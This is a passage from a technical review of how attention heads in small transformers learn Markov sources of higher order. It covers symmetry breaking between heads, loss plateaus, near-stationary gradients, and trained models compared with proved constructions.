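where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The matrices Aᵢ, stacked one behind the other, form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. The model has to write this tensor as a sum of H terms, each a matrix multiplied by a list of attention weights. This is a tensor factorization problem, a type that theorists had already studied in simpler networks.

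Two more assumptions make the analysis manageable. The nonzero matrices have different sizes m₁ > m₂ > …, where mᵢ = ‖Aᵢ‖, and any two are orthogonal, meaning the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. The random matrices in the experiments are nearly orthogonal. With 50 tokens, two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

Rescaling alone does not make random one-hot tokens satisfy the condition on the inputs, although Yüksel and colleagues mention them as an example that satisfies it after rescaling. One-hot vectors have no negative entries, so the cross terms between positions do not average to zero unless the mean is subtracted first.

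The simulation of this problem uses sizes of 2.89, 1.7 and 1. The sum of squared errors therefore starts at 12.2 and drops to 3.9, then 1, and finally 0 as the heads learn one position after another.

### Why the heads start out together

Suppose all value matrices start at zero and attention is even over T positions. The value matrices change first, because the attention scores can change only once the value matrices are nonzero. After a short time t, each value matrix is approximately (t/T) × (A₁ + A₂ + …). The pull toward position i is the inner product of this value matrix with Aᵢ, which is t mᵢ²/T because the Aᵢ are orthogonal. In the simulation, the pull toward position 1 is therefore 2.89 times the pull toward position 2 in every head.

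Theorem 1 covers heads that are exactly equal. If they initially attend to position 1 at least as much as to any other position, they continue to do so. The loss never rises, and only one stationary point satisfies this ordering. Under gradient flow, every head ends with all its attention on position 1 and a value matrix of A₁/H, so the heads' value matrices sum to A₁.

Theorem 2 allows small initial differences between heads. Heads that start within a distance ε of the common path stay within εe^(ct) of it until time log(1/ε)/(2c), where c is a constant. The bound reaches √ε at that time, so heads that start within 0.0001 of the path are still within 0.01 of it. The guaranteed time grows without limit as ε shrinks, but only logarithmically in 1/ε, and if ε = 0 the heads never separate.

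### How one head leaves

The shared solution is a stationary point even though it does not reduce the errors at the other positions. At exactly this solution, no head attends to those positions, so none receives a training signal from them. Training can continue only because the heads still place a little attention there.

The following calculation starts from the paper's equations but goes a step further than the paper does. Let b_h be the small share of attention that head h still has on position 2, and let v_h be the amount of A₂ in its value matrix, measured in units of a matrix of size 1. The error at position 2 raises v_h at the rate m₂b_h. But the head still reads mostly from position 1, where A₂ does not belong, and the resulting error there pushes v_h down in all heads equally. The two effects soon combine to

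rate of change of v_h ≈ m₂ × (b_h − average of b over all heads).

Heads acquire A₂ only through differences between them. A head with more attention than average on position 2 acquires some of A₂, and the others acquire a negative amount that cancels it at position 1. Yüksel and colleagues call this compensation. They observed it in the simulation and in the simplified transformer trained on tokens, where the value matrices of the other two heads turned negative in the direction of A₂ as the first head moved away.

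Attention then follows the value matrix, but slowly. While b_h is small, it grows at the rate 2m₂v_h b_h², because the softmax passes on little of the signal to positions that receive little attention. Suppose one head starts with a share ε on position 2 and the others with none. Dividing the two rates gives b = ε exp(v²H/(H − 1)), and integrating gives a waiting time of about

(√π/2) × √(H/(H − 1)) / (m₂ε).

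For three heads this is 1.09/(m₂ε). With m₂ = 1.7 and an initial share of 1 per cent, the wait is about 64 units of time. After nine tenths of that time, the share has risen only to 3.9 per cent, and then it rises sharply. The loss therefore looks flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the equations are continuous. The formula also fits the effect of the strength ratio, since a weaker group takes longer, and two groups of equal strength take about equally long if the heads have similar shares on them.

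### How much of the departure is proved

Theorem 3 compares the real heads with an idealized system in which one head departs from the others, which remain identical and put all their attention on position 1. The theorem has the same form as Theorem 2, in that if the real heads start close to the idealized ones, they stay close for a limited time.

For the next step, Yüksel and colleagues use a two-timescale approximation, which assumes that the value matrices of the remaining heads adjust instantly to the departing head. Under the resulting simplified equations, the departing head ends with all its attention on position 2 and a value matrix of A₂ (Theorem 4).

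| Result | System it describes | Conclusion | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | identical heads | all heads move to position 1 | position 1 is at least tied for first at the start |
| Theorem 2 | nearly identical heads | they stay near the identical ones | limited time |
| Theorem 3 | one departing head, the rest nearly on position 1 | they stay near the idealized system | limited time |
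| Theorem 4 | one departing head, with instant adjustment by the rest | it moves entirely to position 2 | several conditions on its start and path |

Theorem 4 requires the departing head to favour position 2 over the weaker positions and to have some attention outside positions 1 and 2. The loss must also already be below its plateau value. This condition is mild because the value matrix moves before the attention does. With the simulation's sizes, the simplified equations satisfy it after about 0.16 units of time. The theorem also assumes that the head never returns to position 1, which is an assumption about the whole path and not just the start.

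The approximation is the weakest part of the argument. The paper's Lemma 1 bounds how far the other heads can lag behind their ideal values, but the bound is a constant that need not be small. The calculation above shows that the lag matters however small ε is, because the other heads have to move at a speed comparable to the departing head's. The simplified equations make the departing head's value matrix grow H/(H − 1) times too fast at first. With three heads, the predicted wait is 18 per cent too short. The head probably ends up in the same place, but Theorem 4 does not prove this for the original equations.

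The time limit in Theorem 3 is also severe. The constant c in its proof grows like 1/δ², where δ is the departing head's smallest distance from position 1, while the wait grows like 1/δ. For the theorem to cover the whole wait, log(1/ε) would have to be of order 1/δ³. If δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the other heads would have to start within e^(−1,000,000) of the idealized ones.

Theorem 5 extends Theorem 4 to later heads, but only if the next head to leave has exactly zero attention on the positions that earlier heads have taken over. A softmax with finite scores never produces exactly zero attention. Yüksel and colleagues expect that the proof can cover small positive values but have not carried out this extension.

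Even in the simplified task, no theorem covers training from random initial values to the point where each head attends to one position. The original task is harder because tokens at different positions in a Markov source are correlated, so a head can learn part of one group's effect by attending to another group. The theorems also rely on squared error, the population loss and gradient flow. But unlike the earlier proofs for several parents, they describe attention and value matrices that change together, with no offset assigned to any head.

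### Stages of increasing context length

When the kernel changes with every sequence, training also goes through stages, but these differ in how much context the model matches. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on first-order chains, mostly with two or three tokens. The models first gave every token the same probability. They then set each token's probability to its frequency in the sequence so far, and after a rapid drop in the loss they used the conditional 1-gram. These last two stages are usually called the unigram and bigram solutions.

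The unigram solution may delay learning of the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that overall frequencies no longer helped, the models learned the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. They also found that the first layer's training signal depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights, which helps explain why progress is slow at first and then accelerates.

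Before the model reached the bigram solution, its first layer favoured odd offsets in general, although only offset 1 is useful. The scores in the one-parent example show a similar pattern because the example's two kinds of kernel cancel at even offsets.

There are more plateaus at higher orders. Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on third-order sources. Its loss levelled off near the losses of the unigram, bigram and trigram counting predictors, which match zero, one and two preceding tokens, before it reached the loss of the full third-order counting predictor.

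A smaller experiment, with an order-2 source over five tokens and two heads in the model's first layer, shows how the heads' attention changes meanwhile. Both heads began with even attention and then moved to the previous token, where the loss stalled. Later one of them moved to offset 2. In the task with a fixed kernel, the heads also duplicate each other before one moves away. Chen and colleagues' model skips this stage because each of its heads starts on a different offset.

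### Why the gradient nearly vanishes on a plateau

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus with a formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy. For any parameter θ, the gradient is the average over kernels and sequences of

Σₛ (predicted probability of s − true probability of s) × (derivative of log predicted probability of s with respect to θ).

The gradient for a parameter can therefore be zero even when the predictions are wrong. The errors can cancel if the parameter affects predictions that are too high in the same way as predictions that are too low.

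The second-order kernel used earlier, in which a token equals its later parent with probability 0.9 or 0.8, provides an example. Suppose the last token is a 1, and the model uses the conditional 1-gram on a very long sequence. It then predicts another 1 with probability 0.889 whatever the token before was:

| Token before the last | How often | True probability of a 1 | Predicted minus true | Error × frequency |
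|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 0.9 | −0.0111 | −0.0099 |
| 0 | 11.1% | 0.8 | +0.0889 | +0.0099 |

The two rows cancel because the conditional 1-gram is the average of the two true probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs. Only a parameter whose effect differs between the rows would receive a gradient, and its effect can differ only if the model already has some access to the token before the last.

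Proposition 3.2 in the paper by Varre and colleagues generalizes this. If, at certain weights, the derivatives of the log-probabilities depend only on the kernel and the last few tokens, and the model predicts the correct average given those tokens, then the gradient of the population loss is zero.

They apply this to the design with k copying heads, in which some heads are inactive. An inactive head has a value matrix of zero, and the second layer gives zero weight to its output. Changing only the value matrix has no effect because the second layer's weight on the head's output is still zero. Changing only the second layer has no effect either because the head's output is still zero. The head affects the model's output only when both change, so its effect does not appear in the first derivative.

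The trained model with both heads on the previous token is in a different configuration, since neither head is inactive. The paper's appendix argues that this configuration is also near-stationary. This is because attention on the second-to-last token is close to zero, and the softmax makes its derivative shrink with it, as in the tensor factorization problem.

Theorem 4.1 covers finite sequences and finite weights. If β is the scale of the attention scores and T the length of the sequence, the gradient at the design with inactive heads is, up to constants, at most

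√β × (expected squared error of the counts) + T√β e^(−β).

The first term comes from counting in a finite sequence and the second from the imperfect softmax. For two symbols, 1,000 tokens and a first-order count, there are about 500 matches, so the squared error is at most about 0.001. With β = 14, both terms are between 0.003 and 0.004, leaving out the unknown constants.

The first term shrinks only in proportion to 1/T, apart from the factor √β, and not exponentially as Varre and colleagues state. This is because the expected squared error of a frequency estimated from N observations is p(1 − p)/N for each symbol, where p is the symbol's true probability. The gradient still vanishes in the limit, so the main conclusion holds.

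The sequence length has to grow with β, because at a fixed length a very sharp model gives unseen continuations a probability of order e^(−β), and the loss is about β each time one occurs. The plain count is then a poor solution for training to settle on, and Varre and colleagues acknowledge that the exact estimate transformers learn at finite lengths is unknown. Their two-head experiment used sequences of 32 tokens, in which each of the 25 second-order contexts appears little more than once on average.

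### What near-stationarity leaves open

Plain gradient descent moves slowly where the gradient is small, but a convergence proof would also have to show that training reaches such a point and then leaves it. The gradient is also zero at a minimum, where training would stay, and Theorem 4.1 applies equally to the full solution of the task. A proof would have to examine second derivatives or follow the path of training to distinguish a temporary stop from a final one. Varre and colleagues leave this to future work.

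Even if training does leave, the size of the gradient does not determine how long that takes. Training an inactive head is somewhat like minimizing the loss ½(1 − xy)², where x stands for the head's value matrix and y for the second layer's weight on its output. The gradient is zero at x = y = 0. From x = y = ε, both grow exponentially, so escape takes about log(1/ε) units of time, or 9 units for ε = 0.0001. For a head with nearly all its attention elsewhere, the earlier formula gives a wait proportional to 1/ε, which is about 11,000 units for the same ε with three heads and m₂ = 1.

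Varre and colleagues trained their model with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a small but steady gradient would still produce steps of normal size. Small gradients alone therefore cannot explain the plateaus in that experiment. Random variation between batches may also obscure the weak signal.

The theorem also does not explain the order of the stages. According to the appendix, predictors that match only the token two places back are near-stationary too, at least for inputs of fixed length. With independent random rows in the kernel, neither offset is more informative on average, yet both heads in the experiment went to offset 1 first. One likely reason is that offset 1 is easier to use, because the last position already holds its own token and the model has to copy only one token to each earlier position. Matching on offset 2 alone is harder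 because, as usual with gaps, a single head would have to treat the last position differently from all the others.

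## What trained models are observed to do

When researchers train small transformers on higher-order sources with all the weights changing at once, the models often get past the plateaus and predict about as well as the hand-built designs. It is harder to tell whether they do so in the same way. In the main experiments, the kernel changes with every sequence:

| Experiment | Order | Distinct tokens | Sequence length | Layers | Heads per layer | Optimizer | Result |
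|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | 2 or 3 parents | not stated | not stated | 2 | 2 or 3 | Adam | each first-layer head learns one parent |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | up to 4 | 2 | 32 to 1,024 | 2 | 1 | AdamW, up to 25,000 steps | low test loss |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | up to 8 | 2 | 32 to 1,024 | 3 | 1 | AdamW, up to 25,000 steps | low test loss |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 3 | 2 | 8 to 64 | 2 | 1 | AdamW, 30,000 steps | attention rises up to offset 3, then vanishes |
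| D'Angelo and colleagues | 2 | 5 | up to 1,024 | 2 | 2, then 1 | Adam, 1,000,000 steps | exact and partial matches both count |

AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

### One parent per head

The closest match between a trained model and a proved design comes from Nichani and colleagues. They trained attention-only models on sources with offsets 1 and 2, on sources with offsets 1, 2 and 3, and on a graph in which each position's second parent lies about halfway back to the start. In each case, every first-layer head learned one parent per position. The models also had k heads in the second layer, where the design needs only one.

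The architecture made this outcome easier to reach and recognize. The models were disentangled transformers with a one-hot label for every position, so each head already had a table where it could store its part of the graph.

Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard model, with random 30-dimensional embeddings and a feedforward layer between the attention layers, but only on sources where each position has at most one parent. Its average attention again resembled the graph. But on a random graph, positions without a parent attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly.

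These experiments suggest that k heads are enough in practice, but they don't show that k are necessary, because every model had as many heads as there were parents.

### Why reports about single heads disagree

Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless read this work, together with that of Edelman and colleagues, as a sign that a two-layer model needs about k heads. The stronger evidence came from Edelman and colleagues, who reported that single-head models did no better than bigrams. The single-head models that later succeeded at orders 4 and 8 differed in several ways at once.

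One difference between the studies is that Edelman and colleagues mainly study attention-only models, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues adapted the architecture of GPT-2, which also has nonlinear layers (layer normalization and feedforward layers). The lower bound for attention-only models with two layers and one head applies only from order 4 up, but a small example shows that such models already have trouble at order 2.

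Write the symbols 0 and 1 as −1 and +1, and suppose that the first-layer head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the one before that. Each position then receives one number about its past:

| The two tokens before a position | 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number it receives | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The second layer can compare histories only by multiplying this number by another one that depends on the end of the sequence, so it ranks the four histories in this order or in reverse. If the sequence ends in 0 1, the positions that followed 0 1 cannot score highest once 0 0 and 1 1 have also occurred. Other attention shares have the same problem, because at least two of the four histories always lie between the others or tie with them.

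Such a model could still beat a bigram predictor, because it can pick out the right positions when the sequence ends in 0 0 or 1 1 and otherwise do something close to matching the last token. The lack of nonlinear layers therefore explains why the model would fall short of the conditional 2-gram, but not why it would do no better than a bigram predictor.

Training length could explain the rest. Training stalls on plateaus, one of which is the bigram predictor, so a model whose training ends there looks like one that cannot do better. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their models succeed when trained long enough.

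Training an attention-only, single-head model for just as long on a second-order source would help separate the two explanations. Rajaraman and colleagues show attention-only models with one head at order 1, two at order 2 and three at order 3, so their results don't settle the question.

The trained models also encode position differently from the proved constructions. The parameter list in Rajaraman and colleagues includes a learned vector for each position in the sequence, as in GPT-2, whereas the constructions use relative encodings. A head that attends three positions back must therefore compute the distance from two position vectors of 16 to 64 entries. The low losses suggest that models can learn to do this too, although no proof discussed so far covers it.

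### How much a low loss reveals

Rajaraman and colleagues measure success by the gap between the test loss and the best possible loss, averaged over three runs per order. They draw each row of the kernel uniformly at random. With two symbols, a predictor that knows the kernel then has an average cross-entropy of 0.5, while one that always gives both symbols equal probability has 0.693. If all contexts are equally common, a predictor that ignores one of the k tokens averages pairs of rows and reaches about 0.60 on a very long sequence. A gap well below 0.1 is therefore good evidence that the model uses all k tokens.

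At order 8, the gap has to be smaller. There are 256 contexts, so after 1,024 tokens each has occurred only about four times. A rough calculation that again treats all contexts as equally common puts the best possible average loss over such a sequence at about 0.62. A predictor that ignores the oldest token reaches about 0.66.

Even a perfect loss would not show which circuit a model had learned, because the design with k copying heads, the doubling design and the packed designs all compute the same conditional k-gram and so make the same predictions. Rajaraman and colleagues report losses but no attention maps for the single-head models at orders 4 and 8.

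Rajaraman and colleagues examined the attention patterns in their attention-only models. At order 1, the first layer attended almost entirely to the previous token, with little variation across 100 sequences of 128 tokens. At orders 2 and 3, the attention of some heads varied with the tokens. The researchers attribute this to limited training, because the weights can keep changing after the loss has levelled off. If so, two models with the same loss can be at different stages of forming the circuit.

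### Attention that rises with distance

*What One Cannot, Two Can* gives more direct evidence for a packed history. In a two-layer, single-head model trained on third-order Markov chains, first-layer attention increased from offset 1 to offset 3 and was close to zero at larger offsets. The second layer attended mostly to the positions a conditional 3-gram would use.

The rising pattern is informative because weights that fall with distance would also preserve token order, but the single-head design relies on the oldest token having the largest weight.

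The next step depends on the ratios between the weights, which the published maps do not include. At order 3, the construction can find the oldest token only if that token has more weight than the other two combined. Weights in the ratio 1 : 1.3 : 1.7 also rise with distance and give all eight histories different vectors, but they don't meet this condition because 1.7 is less than the other two weights combined (2.3).

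A feedforward layer could still decode such vectors by learning a separate answer for each of the eight histories. GPT-2's usual proportions would give these models at least 128 hidden units, which is more than enough. The map therefore supports the packing step but doesn't show that the model unpacks the history in the way the proof describes. The map is also an average over sequences, so it would hide any dependence on the tokens.

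The two papers share four authors, and both sets of experiments use adapted versions of the same GPT-2 code, so the later results are not an independent check on the earlier single-head results.

### Combining several history lengths

D'Angelo and colleagues (ICML 2026) question the assumption that a trained head should match the last k tokens exactly. They prove that the design with k copying heads computes a useful predictor even when its softmax is not sharp.

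Let βⱼ be the strength of a match at offset j. An earlier position then has weight exp(sum of βⱼ over the offsets that match), and the prediction is the weighted frequency of the tokens at those positions. If all strengths equal β, a position with m matches has weight

e^(βm) = (1 + γ)^m, where γ = e^β − 1.

Expanding the power gives one term for each subset of the m matching offsets, and a subset of size i contributes γⁱ. The head therefore averages the predictions of counters that match 0, 1, …, k tokens.

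For example, take the sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 at order 3, with β = log 3, so that γ = 2. The last three tokens, 0 0 1, have not occurred before. Positions 4 to 8 have 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1 matches, and weights of 9, 1, 9, 3 and 3. The zeros at positions 4, 6 and 7 have 21 of the total weight of 25, so the model gives 0 a probability of 0.84. The expansion gives the same result:

| Tokens matched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
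|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, over all choices of offsets | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Matches followed by 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Estimate for 0 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 1 | undefined |
| Share in the prediction | 20% | 48% | 32% | 0% |

The full context has not occurred, so its share is zero and the model relies on shorter matches without a separate rule. This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a 1980 method that averages counts for several context lengths. That method uses fixed shares and only unbroken runs of recent tokens, whereas the head's shares depend on the sequence and its matches can have gaps.

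D'Angelo and colleagues also compare the sharp limit to Katz back-off, which uses the longest recent context that has occurred before. With equal strengths, the two can weight positions differently. Among positions 4 to 8 of the example, Katz back-off would use only position 6, which follows 0 1, but a sharp head gives position 4 the same weight as position 6 because position 4 matches at offsets 1 and 3. Unequal strengths would fix this if β₁ > β₂ + β₃ and β₂ > β₃, because more recent matches would then take priority.

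### What the trained heads do with partial matches

D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the best β when the rows are independent and random. For order 2, five tokens and a sequence length of 64, the formula gives β ≈ 2.04, so each match multiplies a position's weight by about 7.7. If all contexts are equally common, exact matches receive only about 43 per cent of the attention. Positions with one match receive about 45 per cent, and those with none receive about 12 per cent.

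In the experiments, the construction with the formula's β came close to the Bayes-optimal prediction. A head with β = 100 behaved like plain counting and did much worse on short sequences. Trained models also spread their attention over partial matches and performed about as well as the construction with the formula's β. When rows are independent, a partial match carries no information about the row the model needs, but it still helps because averaging over many unrelated rows makes the estimate less extreme.

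With a start token, which supplies imaginary counts, the trained models put a fixed share of their attention on that token and the rest on exact matches. Even the construction with β = 100 came close to the optimum when the start token was included.

Partial matches are more useful under the second prior, in which contexts that end in the same token have related rows. With this prior, the trained models kept using partial matches even with a start token, and they beat every fixed amount of smoothing D'Angelo and colleagues tried. A construction with two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂, did about as well as the fully trained models.

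Training made β₁ larger than β₂, so a match on the most recent token counted for more. This is because, under the prior, the probabilities in two rows have a correlation of 6/11 if their contexts share the most recent token and zero if they share only the older one, once the overall token distribution is known. Ideally, a match on the older token alone would therefore add nothing. But β₂ must be positive for a full match to outweigh a match on the most recent token alone, and because the strengths add, a positive β₂ also gives more weight to matches on the older token alone. D'Angelo and colleagues leave the best values of β₁ and β₂ as an open problem.

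The trained models' attention maps and weights support the mechanism, as do their losses. The maps distinguish full, partial and missing matches, and the second layer's weights compare the right offsets. A standard transformer with layer normalization, a feedforward layer and learned embeddings showed the same pattern under the second prior. A stricter test would be to intervene in a trained model, for example by swapping the token that one head has copied and checking whether the prediction changes as the formula requires.

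The model trained for independent rows without a start token began with first-layer heads that already copied from offsets 1 and 2, so that run does not show that training can find such heads. In the runs with a start token, D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the token's vector by hand. Their attention maps for independent rows come from "the converged seed", which suggests that other seeds did not converge.

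One limited theorem about training assumes that the data and the initial weights treat all symbols alike. Gradient flow then preserves that symmetry. If the copying heads in the first layer are also fixed, the second layer can learn only how much weight to give, for each pair of offsets, to the two copied tokens being equal. It cannot learn rules about particular symbols. The theorem does not show that training selects the correct pairs of offsets, so it does not prove convergence.

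### Offsets that change between sequences

In all these experiments, the offsets stay the same and the kernel changes. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which the model must infer from each sequence which offset matters. D'Angelo and Flammarion extend this to sources that mix several offsets in unknown proportions. Both constructions first estimate how likely each offset is to have produced each token. The later one needs only one head per layer.

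D'Angelo and Flammarion's proofs are about the three-layer construction, which carries out one step of mirror descent. The evidence that training finds this construction is experimental and includes a transition matrix, stored in the trained model, that is close to the one in the construction.

A small calculation shows why deeper models might do better. The construction gives offset g a weight proportional to exp(β r_g), where r_g is the average probability that offset g produced a token. Suppose there are two offsets and the kernel repeats a symbol with probability 0.8. On a very long sequence, r₁ − r₂ is 0.072 if the source always uses offset 1, and 0.042 if it does so three quarters of the time:

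| True weight of offset 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with β = 26 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Estimate with β = 41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

No single β is right for both sources, however long the sequence. Further steps of mirror descent can correct the estimate, which fits the finding that deeper trained models perform about as well as several such steps.
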